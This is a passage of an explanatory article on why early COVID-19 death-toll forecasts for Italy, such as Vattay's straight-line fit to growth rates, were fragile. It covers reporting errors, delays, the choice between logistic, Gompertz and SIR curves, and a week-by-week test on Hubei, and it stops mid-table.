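A daily death toll counts deaths by the date officials recorded them, which can be days after people died. Regions send figures late, clerks mistype them, offices slow down at weekends, and authorities later add deaths they had missed or remove ones they had misclassified. Vattay's line for Italy uses only about a week of data, so small errors in the counts can change the forecast a lot.

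### How 100 misplaced deaths change the forecast

Italy reported 175 deaths on Saturday 14 March and 368 on Sunday. If 100 of Sunday's deaths belonged in Saturday's bulletin, the weekend figures would be 275 and 268, and the total on Sunday evening would stay the same. But refitting the line to the two-day growth rates from 11 to 17 March would lower the forecast final total from 6,180 to 5,400.

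| Change to the official series | Final total, two-day rates | Final total, single-day rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,180 | 6,110 |
| 100 deaths moved from 15 March back to 14 March | 5,400 | 5,240 |
| 100 deaths moved from 17 March to 18 March | 5,310 | 4,680 |
| 100 older deaths added on 17 March | 7,430 | 9,220 |

The points at either end of the series have the most influence on the line's slope, so an error in the last day's count changes the forecast most. An error that flattens the line also changes the forecast more than one that steepens it by the same amount, because a slightly flatter line takes much longer to reach zero. With two-day rates, 100 extra deaths on 17 March add 1,250 to the forecast, while 100 missing deaths subtract 870.

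A miscount changes both coordinates of a point on the plot, because cumulative deaths are the horizontal coordinate and the divisor in the growth rate. Adding 100 deaths to Saturday's bulletin by moving them from a later one shifts that day's point right from 1,441 deaths to 1,541 and raises its growth rate from 14.7% to 17.0%. It also lowers Monday's rate from 16.6% to 14.3%, because Monday's two-day rate measures growth since Saturday. Ordinary least squares assumes that the horizontal positions are exact and that the errors in different points are unrelated, but neither is true here. The vertical errors matter more in this example, since the horizontal shift alone would lower the forecast by only about 140 deaths.

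### Late figures, skipped days and weekends

Late figures were common in Italy. On 11 March the country announced 2,313 new cases, but ANSA reported that 600 of them belonged to the previous day and had missed that evening's bulletin. Typing errors also shifted counts from one day to the next. Worldometer, a statistics website, found that on 26 March the civil protection department had entered 449 total deaths for Piedmont instead of 499. As a result, the national increase was reported as 662 instead of 712, and the next day's as 969 instead of 919. Daily deaths had risen by 29%, but the uncorrected figures showed a rise of 46%.

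Vattay's two-day average partly corrects such errors. Both versions of the Piedmont figures add up to 1,631 deaths over the two days, so the two-day rate for 27 March is correct. The rates for 26 and 28 March are still wrong, but by half as much as single-day rates would be. In the table above, averaging reduces the error caused by a short count on the last day from 1,430 deaths to 870. The error caused by the weekend shift falls only from 870 to 780.

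Vattay's averaging formula understates fast growth because it divides both days' deaths by the later total. An outbreak growing at a steady 20% a day gets a two-day rate of 18%, while one growing at 5% gets 4.9%. This lowers the early, fast part of the series more than the later part, so the decline in the growth rate looks gentler than it was. Neighbouring two-day rates also share a day of deaths, so seven of them contain less information than seven independent measurements.

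Another approach is to edit the totals before fitting. The simplest edit handles a day when the authority publishes nothing and the old total stands. The growth rate drops to zero for that day, and the next bulletin contains two days of deaths. The usual repair replaces the repeated total with the average of the totals on either side. In the invented outbreak from the first section, the totals 400, 500 and 625 reflect a steady growth rate of 20% a day. If the middle figure is missing, the repair puts 512.5 in its place, and the growth rates become 22% and 18%. This small error looks like a slowdown that never happened. The repair also has to wait for the next bulletin, and in a small region it can mistake a day without deaths for a skipped day and change a total that was right.

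Weekends regularly cause the same problem. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, attributes the marked weekly cycle in reported deaths to weekly patterns in reporting delays. The cycle is much weaker in British counts by date of death and vanishes in Swedish ones, as expected if reporting delays cause it. The epidemic appears to slow when the series ends on a weekend dip and to speed up when it ends on the catch-up day.

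A two-day average can't remove a seven-day cycle. The usual remedies are to average over a whole week or, as Wood does, to estimate a separate effect for each day of the week. Both take more data than an early forecaster has. A seven-day growth rate needs the total from a week earlier, so Italy's nine totals from 9 to 17 March would give only two points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

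### Batches of old deaths and downward corrections

On 13 February 2020, Hubei added roughly 13,000 cases to its total after it began accepting clinical diagnoses. Those people had fallen ill over the preceding days and weeks. Death tolls can jump in the same way, as Wuhan's did in April 2020. Adding a batch of old deaths produces one very high growth rate on the plot. Every later rate is then slightly lower than it would have been, because the divisor now includes them.

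The usual repair is to multiply all the earlier totals by a constant factor greater than one, so that they lead smoothly into the new total. If Italy had added 100 old deaths on 17 March, the count would have been 2,603 instead of 2,503, and the factor would be 2,603/2,503, or 1.04. Rescaling restores all the original growth rates because the factor cancels out of them, and the final total becomes 6,430 instead of the 7,430 in the table.

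But rescaling is correct only if the missing deaths built up in proportion to the reported ones. Suppose all 100 people had died before 9 March. The right correction would be to add 100 to every total, and the forecast would be 7,450. Rescaling would make the forecast about 1,000 too low, while a forecaster who did nothing would be almost exactly right by luck. The only safe solution is to assign each death to the day it occurred, but authorities often don't publish those dates when they announce a revision.

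Authorities sometimes lower the total because they decide that some earlier deaths had another cause or that they counted some twice. The day's growth rate is then negative, so its point falls below the horizontal axis and pulls the line down. The repair is the same as for a batch, except that the factor is below one, and it relies on the same assumption about proportions.

During the West African Ebola epidemic, corrections often made the cumulative counts fall significantly from one report to the next, according to *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (2015). Subtracting each count from the next would therefore have given negative numbers of new cases. The modellers avoided this by fitting the cumulative counts directly, although they knew that doing so could make their estimates look too precise.

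In *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of noise and estimated the reproduction number from each. When they used cumulative counts, their 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. An error in one day's total carries over into the next day's, but the fitting method assumes the errors are independent. They advise modellers to fit new cases, never running totals. Vattay's method fits growth rates, in which much of the carried-over error cancels, but plots them against running totals.

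Forecasters can also create a false correction by switching sources. Istituto Superiore di Sanità's *Integrated surveillance of COVID-19 in Italy* (2020), a bulletin from the national health institute, lists 2,390 deaths as of 18 March. ANSA reported that the civil protection department's figure that evening was 2,978. A forecaster who used the department's 2,503 for 17 March and the institute's figure for the next day would record minus 113 deaths for 18 March.

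### Why the newest days look like a slowdown

Authorities can count deaths by the day they were reported or the day they occurred. Counting by date of death gives a more accurate picture of the past, but the counts for the most recent days are always incomplete because some deaths haven't been recorded yet.

Suppose that half of all deaths are recorded on the day they occur, 80% by the next day and all of them by the day after that. The outbreak is growing at a steady rate, with each day's deaths making up 20% of the total to date. If 100 people die on day 4, 125 on day 5 and 156 on day 6, the records on the evening of day 6 contain 100, 100 and 78 of these deaths. The growth rates calculated from them are 20%, 16.7% and 11.5%, which appear to show the start of a steep decline. A week later, the rate for all three days will be 20%, but the two most recent days in the series will then be incomplete.

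Nowcasting corrects this by estimating the deaths that have occurred but are not yet in the records. In the example, a forecaster who knows the usual delays can divide the 78 deaths by 0.5 and the 100 deaths on day 5 by 0.8, which recovers 156 and 125. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, turn this idea, which insurers also use to estimate unreported claims, into a general method:

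1. Arrange past counts in a table with a row for each date and a column for each delay. The bottom right corner is empty because those reports haven't arrived.
2. Use the older rows to estimate what share of events arrives after each delay.
3. Divide each recent count by the share that should have arrived by now.
4. Repeat the exercise for past dates, compare the estimates with what later arrived, and use the errors to put a range around the current estimate.

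Johnson and colleagues tested the method on German COVID-19 hospital admissions, making a new estimate every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022 and comparing it with the data available 40 days later. The 50% prediction intervals contained the later figure 55% of the time and the 95% intervals contained it 96% of the time, so both were slightly wider than necessary. On norovirus cases in England, the method had less than half the error of repeating the previous week's counts, although a more elaborate statistical model reduced the error by another 35%.

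The main weakness is the assumption that reporting delays stay the same. All the norovirus models did badly on 14 January 2024, when counts for the latest two days appear to have been unusually incomplete. *An application of nowcasting methods*, the source of those data, likewise found that using partial counts worked better than discarding them, but that the results depended on how consistently laboratories reported.

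Other methods allow the delay to change over time. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) estimated COVID-19 deaths in Brazil about as well as an earlier method with less flexible delays, and described the changing delays better. In *Nowcast-It*, Tariq, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate delays from only the most recent weeks, because conflict and data corrections kept altering them during the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This leaves less data for estimating the delay.

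Nowcasting would not have fixed the Italian forecast in March 2020, because it needs both the date of death and the date of report, and the evening bulletins gave only a new total. The German test also used 120 days of data for each estimate, but Italy's first COVID-19 death had occurred less than a month earlier. Users can apply reporting delays estimated from another place or group, but when Johnson and colleagues applied national delays to separate German age groups, the error rose by 14%.

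Vattay took the Italian figures from Johns Hopkins University, which counted deaths by the date they were reported. Each day's count in such a series is complete when it appears, so there is no false dip at the end, but it mixes recent deaths with older ones. *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution* (2025) notes that deaths in the university's American data were often reported days or even weeks late, and that these counts were considerably noisier than counts by date of death. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) reports that they also gave more biased estimates of the share of hospital patients who die. The counts by date of death were available only long afterwards.

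### When the reporting system can't keep up

If an overloaded reporting system misses a growing share of deaths, the growth rate estimated from the counts will be too low. Champredon and Earn (2016), in *Understanding apparently non-exponential outbreaks*, point out that an exponentially growing epidemic can strain surveillance so much that the share of cases reported falls as cases rise. Reported growth then looks slower than exponential even though the disease is spreading as fast as before.

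A variation on the invented outbreak can show how far this might mislead a forecaster. The outbreak keeps growing at 20% a day after day 5, but officials can process no more than 125 deaths a day.

| Day | True total | Reported total | Reported growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 625 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 781 | 750 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 977 | 875 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 1,221 | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 1,526 | 1,125 | 11.1% |

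A straight line fits the reported growth rates quite well and forecasts a final total of about 1,720 deaths. The true total passes that figure the next day, reaching 1,907. The only signs of the mistake in the reported series are a slight bend in the points and a suspiciously constant 125 deaths a day. Real overload would produce less regular counts, which would make it harder to spot.

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, argue that falling reporting rates can easily hide exponential growth, whereas it is hard for reporting to exaggerate growth for more than a few days.

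Italy's official count missed many deaths. A report by the national health institute and Istat, summarised by ANSA (2020), found 25,354 more deaths between 20 February and the end of March than the average for the same period in 2015–2019. That is more than twice the 10,943 deaths that Riccardo and colleagues counted among confirmed cases by 31 March. Some of the additional deaths had causes other than COVID-19, and the gap alone doesn't show whether the missed share was growing. If the share was growing, the official growth rate fell faster than the true one.

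### From infection to death

The lag between infections and deaths has two parts, the incubation period and the time from first symptoms to death. Wood cites a study in which the incubation period had a median of 5.2 days and lasted 2 to 11 days for 95% of people. For the time from symptoms to death, Wood combines three early estimates based on only 99 patients in total. The estimates have means of 17.8, 20 and 20.2 days and standard deviations of 8.4, 10 and 11.6 days.

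Other early figures were shorter. *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19*, which pooled studies published up to 11 March 2020, gives a mean of 15.9 days from symptoms to death. *Epidemiological analysis of the early 38 fatalities in Hubei, China* reports a median of 12.5 days, with the middle half of patients dying after 10 to 16 days. In Italy, the median was 8 days in the Istituto Superiore di Sanità's report of 20 March and 10 days in its report of 2 April (Istituto Superiore di Sanità, 2020).

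Part of the explanation is that the data are incomplete, as they are for the newest days of a death count. In a growing outbreak most patients have fallen ill recently, so those who have already died are mainly the ones who died quickly. The slower deaths enter the data later and lengthen the average. In *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections*, correcting for this raised the mean time from falling ill to death among 34 patients from 14.5 days to 20.2.

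Adding the incubation period to Wood's three estimates gives a mean of about 25 days from infection to death, with a standard deviation of about 10 days. Wood describes this delay with a log-normal curve, with a long tail of slow deaths. On such a curve, about 11% of those who will die have died within two weeks of infection, 41% within three, 69% within four and 85% within five. Counting deaths by date of report adds a further delay.

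A new measure can affect deaths a little sooner than the 25-day average suggests. When infections double every three days, recent infections far outnumber older ones, so deaths that come soon after infection dominate the daily count. On the same curve, people who die in such an outbreak were infected only about two weeks earlier on average. Once infections stop growing, that average rises towards 25 days.

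Pellis and colleagues found that measures typically took at least nine days to show in confirmed cases, long enough for cases to grow eightfold. The first signs should appear in deaths after about two to three weeks, and most of the effect should take about five weeks to appear. The delay from infection to death varies so much from person to person that even a sudden fall in infections produces a gradual decline in deaths. Shifting the curve of deaths back by three weeks therefore doesn't recover the curve of infections.

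## The choice of curve and the width of the error bars

Even with perfect counts, a forecaster has to decide which curve the epidemic will follow. A straight line fitted to Italy's seven two-day growth rates for 11 to 17 March, plotted against cumulative deaths, reaches zero at 6,180 deaths. When the same growth rates are plotted against the logarithm of cumulative deaths, the line reaches zero at 24,100. The second line fits slightly better, accounting for 74% of the variation in the growth rates compared with 63%, but with seven points that difference is too small to decide between them.

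### The Gompertz curve

The second line describes a Gompertz curve, named after Benjamin Gompertz, who published the formula in 1825 in a study of human mortality. Its growth rate is

λ(N) = α ln(N∞/N)

where α sets how quickly growth slows. On a logistic curve, every further 1,000 deaths lower the growth rate by the same amount. On a Gompertz curve, every doubling of the death toll does, and in the Italian fit each doubling takes off 4.2 percentage points. The two fits agree at the last data point, 2,503 deaths, where both give a growth rate of just under 14% a day. By 5,006 deaths the logistic rate is down to 4.3%, while the Gompertz rate is still 9.5%.

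The growth rate of a Gompertz curve also falls by a constant percentage each day, about 6% in this case. Daily deaths peak when the total reaches 37% of N∞, compared with 50% on a logistic curve, so the decline lasts much longer than the rise.

There is a way to turn the whole curve into a straight line. The quantity ln(N∞/N) shrinks by the same factor every day:

ln(N∞/N) = ln(N∞/N0) e^(−αt)

Taking logarithms again and changing the sign gives

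−ln(ln(N∞/N)) = αt − ln(ln(N∞/N0))

If N∞ is correct, the left-hand side rises in a straight line over time with slope α. A forecaster can therefore try different final totals and keep the one that makes the points straightest. Here are the results for three trial totals, using Italy's nine death tolls from 9 to 17 March.

| Trial final total (N∞) | Variation that a straight line accounts for |
|---|---|
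| 6,000 | 99.4% |
| 24,000 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.6% |

The plots for all three trial totals look straight. While N is small compared with N∞, taking the logarithm twice almost eliminates the differences between the plots, and only data from later in the epidemic can distinguish them.

The Gompertz total is also very sensitive to α. *A parsimonious description and cross-country analysis of COVID-19 epidemic curve* (2020) points out that the death toll depends exponentially on the ratio between the early growth rate and the rate at which growth decays:

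N∞ = N0 e^(λstart/α)

In the Italian fit, N0 is 463, the starting growth rate is 23.9% a day and α is 0.0606, so the ratio of the growth rate to α is 3.95. If α were 10% lower, the forecast would rise from 24,100 deaths to 37,400. A logistic forecast with the same starting growth rate would rise by only 11% if its slope were 10% lower.

### The bell curve

A third approach ignores cumulative deaths and fits the daily counts. Linton (2020), in *When will the Covid-19 pandemic peak?*, fitted a quadratic to the logarithm of each country's daily cases or deaths over the latest 21 days (after adding one to each count, because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist):

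ln(daily count + 1) = a + bt + ct²

If c is negative, the daily counts trace a bell curve, the shape of the normal distribution. The peak comes at t = −b/(2c), and the area under the curve gives the final total. If c is positive, the curve bends upwards and has no peak.

With Italy's eight daily death counts from 10 to 17 March, c is slightly positive, so this method gives no final total. Moving 100 deaths from 15 March back to 14 March, the reporting error considered in the previous section, makes c negative, and the forecast becomes a peak around 14 April and about 60,000 deaths in total. Linton's 21-day window would give a steadier answer, but Italy did not yet have 21 days of substantial death counts.

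Linton published wide ranges for the peak dates. On 2 April the method put the peak of British cases 15 days ahead, plus or minus 31 days, and the peak of British deaths 29 days ahead, plus or minus 107. For cases in the Philippines it gave 277 days, plus or minus 30,789 (about 84 years). It could not yet estimate a peak in deaths for ten countries, including the United States and Germany. The paper gave no range for its headline forecast of about 255,000 British cases.

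### Deriving an equation for deaths from the SIR model

The logistic, Gompertz and bell curves are only shapes, but in the April paper Vattay derived a curve from the SIR model. The model divides the P people the disease can reach into S susceptible, I infected and R removed. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β while everyone is susceptible, and recovers or dies at a rate γ, so R0 = β/γ. Deaths are a fixed fraction f of removed people.

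The removed group grows by γI a day, so deaths grow by

dN/dt = fγI

The susceptible group shrinks by βSI/P a day. Replacing I with (dN/dt)/(fγ) gives an equation that links susceptible people directly to deaths:

(1/S) dS/dt = −(R0/ND) dN/dt, where ND = fP

ND is the number of deaths there would be if everyone within reach caught the disease. The solution is

S = P e^(−R0 N/ND)

Everyone is susceptible, infected or removed, so I = P − S − R, and R is N/f. Putting these into the first equation leaves cumulative deaths as the only variable:

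dN/dt = γ [ND (1 − e^(−R0 N/ND)) − N]

(Vattay reaches the same equation by integrating the SIR equation for infected people.) Dividing by N gives the growth rate, and expanding the exponential shows how it falls:

λ(N) = γ [(R0 − 1) − (R0²/2)(N/ND) + (R0³/6)(N/ND)² − …]

The first two terms alone give the straight line of the logistic curve. The third term is positive, so the growth rate falls steeply at first and then more gently. If a forecaster fits a line to the early, steep part, the line will reach zero too soon and the forecast death toll will be too low.

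The size of that error depends on R0. The table compares the exact equation with a line that follows its initial slope.

| R0 | Growth rate at half the final total, as a share of the initial rate | Total forecast by the early line, as a share of the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 76% |
| 2.1 | 37% | 61% |
| 3.0 | 30% | 47% |
| 4.7 | 22% | 34% |

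Vattay considers the logistic curve a good approximation when R0 is below 2.3. But the table has no sharp break there, and even at 2.1 a line fitted early in the epidemic misses more than a third of the deaths. The approximation replaces e^(−y) with 1 − y + y²/2, which is accurate to within 10% only while y is below 0.7, and y reaches 1.7 by the end of an epidemic with an R0 of 2.1.

An R0 of 2.1 is Vattay's estimate for Hubei, where the growth rates did look nearly straight. The line through them starts at about 500 deaths and covers the rest of the outbreak, so it cuts across a mild bend instead of following the steep beginning. With a larger R0 the bend is too strong for that. For Italy, using data up to 13 April, Vattay estimated an R0 of 4.7 and an ND of about 30,000, and drew straight lines along the SIR curve from three different points. With those estimates, a line that follows the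 curve's slope at the very start reaches zero at about 10,100 deaths. A line from 10,000 deaths reaches zero at 20,000, and one from 20,000 deaths at 27,200. The curve itself ends at just under 30,000. Each new line gives a higher total even though nothing about the epidemic has changed. (Whether this curvature explains the failure of the March forecast is a question for a later section.)

The SIR equation has a mechanism behind it, in which the curve bends because susceptible people run out, but this isn't obviously the right mechanism for Italy. At an infection fatality ratio of 1%, an ND of 30,000 means the virus could reach only three million Italians, about 5% of the population. Vattay's explanation is that the lockdown confined the disease to households and other small groups, where infected and susceptible people were shut in together. That may be partly true, but a gradual fall in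 contacts could produce a similar bend.

The equation's parameters are hard to estimate too. *What Can We Estimate From Fatality and Infectious Case Data* fitted SIR models to several countries and could estimate the timing of the peak quite sharply, but it could not determine R0. Vattay's own paper gives a total for Italy of about 30,000 using the full equation, and 34,335 plus or minus 2,331 using a simplified version for the period after the peak.

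### A close fit to the past

Italy had many more confirmed cases than deaths, so the cases give a cleaner comparison. *Data analysis on Coronavirus spreading by macroscopic growth laws* (Castorina, Iorio and Lanteri, 2020) fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to these cases in late March.

| | Official count | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 74,386 | 75,404 | 74,921 |
| 26 March | 80,589 | 80,634 | 81,319 |
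| 27 March | 86,498 | 85,520 | 87,890 |
| 31 March (forecast) | | 100,932 | 115,433 |
| Final total (forecast) | | 119,238 | 364,431 |

Both curves are within 2% of the official count on all three days, but one gives a final total three times the other's. For China, where the outbreak was nearly over, the same two curves gave 80,276 and 83,728, a difference of 4%. The choice of curve matters most while much of the outbreak is still to come, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

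Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, compared several curves on confirmed cases from the early epidemics of 28 countries. The Gompertz curve fitted best, with an average R² of 0.998, where R² is the share of variation that a curve accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. A quadratic in time came second with 0.992, and exponential growth came last with 0.957. But the Gompertz fit did not yield a full set of parameters for two countries, and many of its final totals were unrealistic. For China it put the limit at 0.014% of the population, or nearly 200,000 people, more than twice the 81,897 cases China had when its outbreak was almost over. The parameters of a more flexible version of the logistic curve could not be determined for any of the 28 countries.

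An R² of 0.998 is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any rising curve fits a running total well. A straight line through Italy's nine death tolls from 9 to 17 March has an R² of 0.98, even though the line implies a constant 252 deaths a day and daily deaths doubled over that period.

The quadratic did better at forecasting than its second place suggests. It rises forever, so its forecasts don't depend on estimating a final total. For forecasts up to ten days ahead, the later count fell within the quadratic's 95% range about half the time. Fitted to only the first ten days of data from Portugal, the quadratic predicted 24,957 cases for the last day of the comparison, the Gompertz curve predicted 18,953, and the exponential predicted 34 million, more than three times Portugal's population. The actual count was 23,683.

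### The range around 6,000

Vattay gave no range for the forecast of 5,996 deaths, but did publish one for the slope of the line, 4.05 ± 1.13 in units of 10⁻⁵ per death. If 1.13 is the standard error, the 95% range for the slope is about 1.79 to 6.31, or two standard errors either way.

Turning that into a range of death tolls takes some care. It would be wrong to hold the intercept at 24.3% and change only the slope, because a steeper line through the same points also has a higher intercept. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its points, so the natural pivot is the middle of the data. For the seven points from 11 to 17 March, that is 1,574 deaths, where Vattay's line has a height of 17.9%. The final total is then

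N∞ = 1,574 + 0.179 / slope

The steepest slope in the range gives 4,400 deaths and the shallowest gives 11,600. The range of deaths is lopsided, extending 1,600 below the forecast and 5,600 above it, because the slope is in the denominator.

Two standard errors are also too few for so little data. With seven points and two estimated parameters, the correct multiplier for a 95% range is 2.57, which widens the range to between 4,200 and 17,200. For a 99% range the multiplier is 4.03, and the range has no upper limit because it includes a slope of zero, which would mean that growth wasn't slowing at all.

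These ranges also depend on the straight line being the right curve. The Gompertz fit to the same seven points gives 24,100 deaths, which is outside both 95% ranges. The Gompertz range at two standard errors is about 9,100 to 600,000. A forecaster who reports only the logistic range leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of curve.

Forecasts of Italy's confirmed cases show how misleading a narrow range can be. Castorina and colleagues' logistic total had an error of 2,630, so two errors either way give 114,000 to 124,500. *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* (Sanchez-Caballero, Selles and colleagues, 2020) fitted a logistic curve to Italian cases up to 1 April and obtained a 95% range of 134,000 to 139,000, with an R² of 0.9996. The two groups used the same curve and data only a few days apart, yet their ranges don't overlap. Both ranges were also far too low.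 Istat's later estimate of 1.48 million infections was six times the official count, which implies roughly 250,000 confirmed cases.

### Why cumulative counts make a forecast look too precise

Both groups had fitted running totals. In simulations by King and colleagues, this method produced 99% intervals that contained the true reproduction number only about 25% of the time. The estimates were fairly accurate on average, but the intervals were too narrow, for three reasons.

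Errors in a running total are not independent. Suppose that each day's count is wrong by about 50 deaths in either direction, at random. After nine days the total is typically wrong by about 150, because the error in a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of days. The totals for days eight and nine share eight of these daily errors, so if one is too high, the other very likely is too. Ordinary least squares treats the errors in the two totals as independent.

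Adding up the counts also smooths them, so the totals lie close to the fitted curve and the data look less noisy than they are. When King and colleagues fitted the same model to Ebola data from Sierra Leone, they estimated the noise parameter at 0.04 from weekly counts and 0.0011 from cumulative ones.

The third reason is chance in the epidemic itself. A logistic curve or an ordinary SIR model is deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same future. In a real outbreak, one infected person may infect nobody and another may infect twenty, and those differences compound. A realistic range should therefore widen quickly further into the future. King and colleagues recommend stochastic models, which include this randomness and gave their forecast for Sierra Leone a much wider range.

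Vattay's growth rates avoid part of the first problem, but not the third. The straight-line fit doesn't account for random variation after the last data point, and the standard error of its slope reflects only the scatter around the line so far.

### An epidemic that slows without stopping

Every curve with a final total assumes that the epidemic will end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, examined what happens without that assumption. They added a group of susceptible people confined at home to the SIR model. People enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. They leave because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. Infections decline if enough people stay in, but if too many leave, the growth in infections slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate.

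An epidemic that is ending and one that is settling into slower growth look much the same at first. In one set of parameters from the Spanish data, infections grow at a rate of 0.40 a day before confinement, doubling in under two days. Under confinement the rate falls towards 0.022 a day, at which infections take about a month to double. A forecaster who extended this 95% decline would expect growth to reach zero within days, but in the model growth stays positive until the disease runs out of susceptible people.

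Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's active cases up to 29 March, more than two weeks after the lockdown began. They used a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable different parameter values are given the data, rather than choosing a single best fit. Their fit gave a 26% probability that the confinement would make the epidemic peak, and a 74% probability that it would slow the spread without stopping it.

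Cases peaked around 18 April, after Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. The forecast applied only to the earlier, looser measures, so nobody can use the peak to check the 26%.

The end date remained uncertain even after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the model's predicted dates for active cases falling below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October. Better counts would not have removed this uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated artificial data from the model without any noise or gaps, fitted the growing phase, and still obtained a wide range of possible outcomes. They had chosen parameters for an epidemic that confinement does not control, yet the fit gave a 3% chance that confinement would control it. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

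The reason is exponential growth. If infections grow by 3% a day under one set of parameters and shrink by 2% a day under another, the two are hard to tell apart from a few days of noisy data. After a month, the first gives more than four times as many infections as the second, and after two months about twenty times as many.

Castro and colleagues ask in their title whether anyone can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point and end while it is still spreading, and they answer, "No, they can't." One model of one country can't establish a claim that strong. Sanchez-Caballero and colleagues, for example, maintain that their logistic method can predict the peak about a week ahead. But their curve always has a peak, so it could never have shown that a peak might not come.

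### When the final total becomes visible

Simulations give a rough idea of how long a forecaster has to wait to estimate an epidemic's final total. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) generated 500 noisy versions of an outbreak following a generalised logistic curve, then fitted the same curve to longer and longer stretches of each. They knew the curve was correct, which no real forecaster does, but the final total was still the hardest parameter to estimate. Data from before the peak did little to narrow the estimate. With noisier counts, the uncertainty could even grow as the outbreak began to slow, before dropping sharply once the fit included days after the peak.

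The problem largely disappears with data from an entire outbreak. In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) simulated complete outbreaks of mpox, Ebola and COVID-19 and recovered the parameters of several curves, including the Gompertz and generalised logistic, at noise levels of up to 20%. For Ebola, the estimated final total was within three cases of the true value of 11,000. That is implausibly accurate if every weekly count is really 20% off, since noise of that size should move the total by a percent or more. Still, it makes sense that a curve's final level is easy to estimate once the data have reached it.

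Italy was nowhere near that point on 17 March. On Vattay's own curve the peak was still two days away.

### What a forecaster could have said on 17 March

A forecast for the next few days was still possible because the curves had not yet diverged. Starting from 2,503 deaths, the logistic fit gives about 3,200 for 19 March and the Gompertz fit about 3,300. For 23 March they give 4,400 and 5,100. The official count that day was 6,077, so neither curve gave an accurate forecast even six days ahead.

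An honest forecast of the final total would have been conditional. If growth kept falling in a straight line, Italy could expect between 4,200 and 17,200 deaths. If it followed a Gompertz curve, the total could be in the tens of thousands or much higher. The data were not enough to show which was more likely, and both forecasts depended on the lockdown staying in place and the share of infections ending in death staying the same. This would have been less useful to a government than a single number, but officials could have seen from it that they should not plan for 6,000 deaths.

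Castorina and colleagues suggest a more practical use for the curves, which is to refit them every day and see which one the new counts follow. Counts at or below the logistic curve are a good sign. Counts near the Gompertz curve mean that containment is weaker and the total will be much larger, and counts near the exponential curve mean that containment isn't working. The predicted final totals are worth considering only once they stop changing from day to day.

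## Testing the method on a finished outbreak

Before applying the method to Italy, Vattay tried it on Hubei, where the outbreak was almost over by mid-March. Hubei's daily growth rate of deaths fluctuated around 25 to 30% in late January and then dropped to about 10%. From 5 February, when the province had counted 549 deaths, the rate fell in a roughly straight line. A fit to the data up to 17 March gave λ0 = 0.146 and a final total of 3,158 deaths.

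### The 39-day check

Vattay then used the end-date formula to calculate how long the outbreak should have lasted. Hubei had 3,111 deaths on 17 March, which is 98.5% of 3,158, so Vattay set the remaining share p at 0.015:

t = [ln(3,158/549 − 1) − ln 0.015] / 0.146 = (1.56 + 4.20) / 0.146 = 39.4 days

Vattay compared this with an observed 40 days and called it very precise. (The interval was actually 41 days, because 2020 was a leap year.)

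This is weak evidence that anyone could have forecast the end. Besides the starting count, the formula needs three numbers, and a forecaster on 5 February would have known none of them. Vattay estimated λ0 and N∞ from the whole outbreak and took p from the count on the day the formula was supposed to predict. The calculation therefore finds the day on which a curve reaches 3,111 deaths, using a curve fitted to data that include that day.

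The check provides some evidence because Vattay fitted growth rates, not totals. The curve's total over six weeks could therefore have been far from the actual number of deaths, and probably would have been if the growth rates had followed a strongly bent line. The result supports the claim that a logistic curve describes Hubei's reported deaths, but it doesn't show that the curve could have been identified in advance.

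Even the close match depends heavily on the fitted total of 3,158 deaths. Hubei's count passed that total about a week after the paper's date and stood at 3,222 on 16 April, only 2% higher. If the formula uses 3,222 and the same λ0, the 3,111 deaths recorded by 17 March leave a remaining share of 3.4%, and the calculated length drops to 34 days.

### Repeating the forecast week by week

A rolling-origin test shows what a forecaster could have known at the time. It works like this:

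1. Pick a past date and take the figures as they stood that evening, without any later corrections.
2. Apply rules fixed in advance for choosing the starting day, repairing gaps and fitting the line.
3. Write down the forecast total and end date, with a range.
4. Move to the next date and repeat, however good or bad the last forecast looks.
5. Once the outbreak is over, score every forecast against the outcome and against a crude alternative, such as assuming no further deaths.

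*Regional Resource Assessment During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Italy* follows much the same routine with confirmed cases. Its first forecast fits an exponential curve to six days of Italian data and predicts 1,086 infections for the seventh. The study compares that prediction with the official count, adds a day to the data and fits again. Forecasting the next day is much easier than forecasting the final total, so a method can pass a one-day test and still fail to predict the total, which is what Vattay wanted it to do.

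The Johns Hopkins University series that Vattay used is the obvious choice for Hubei. It repeats the previous day's total on 12, 21 and 23 February. After the usual repair for skipped days, a fit to the two-day growth rates from 5 February to 17 March gives λ0 = 0.146 and N∞ = 3,158, the same as Vattay's results. The table shows the results of repeating this procedure at weekly intervals, using only the data up to each date. The errors are relative to the 3,222 deaths Hubei had reported by 16 April.

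| Data up to | Deaths so far | Forecast final total | Error in the total | Error in deaths still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | 1,068 | 2,860 | −11% | −17% |
| 18 February | 1,921 | 3,510 | +9% | +22% |
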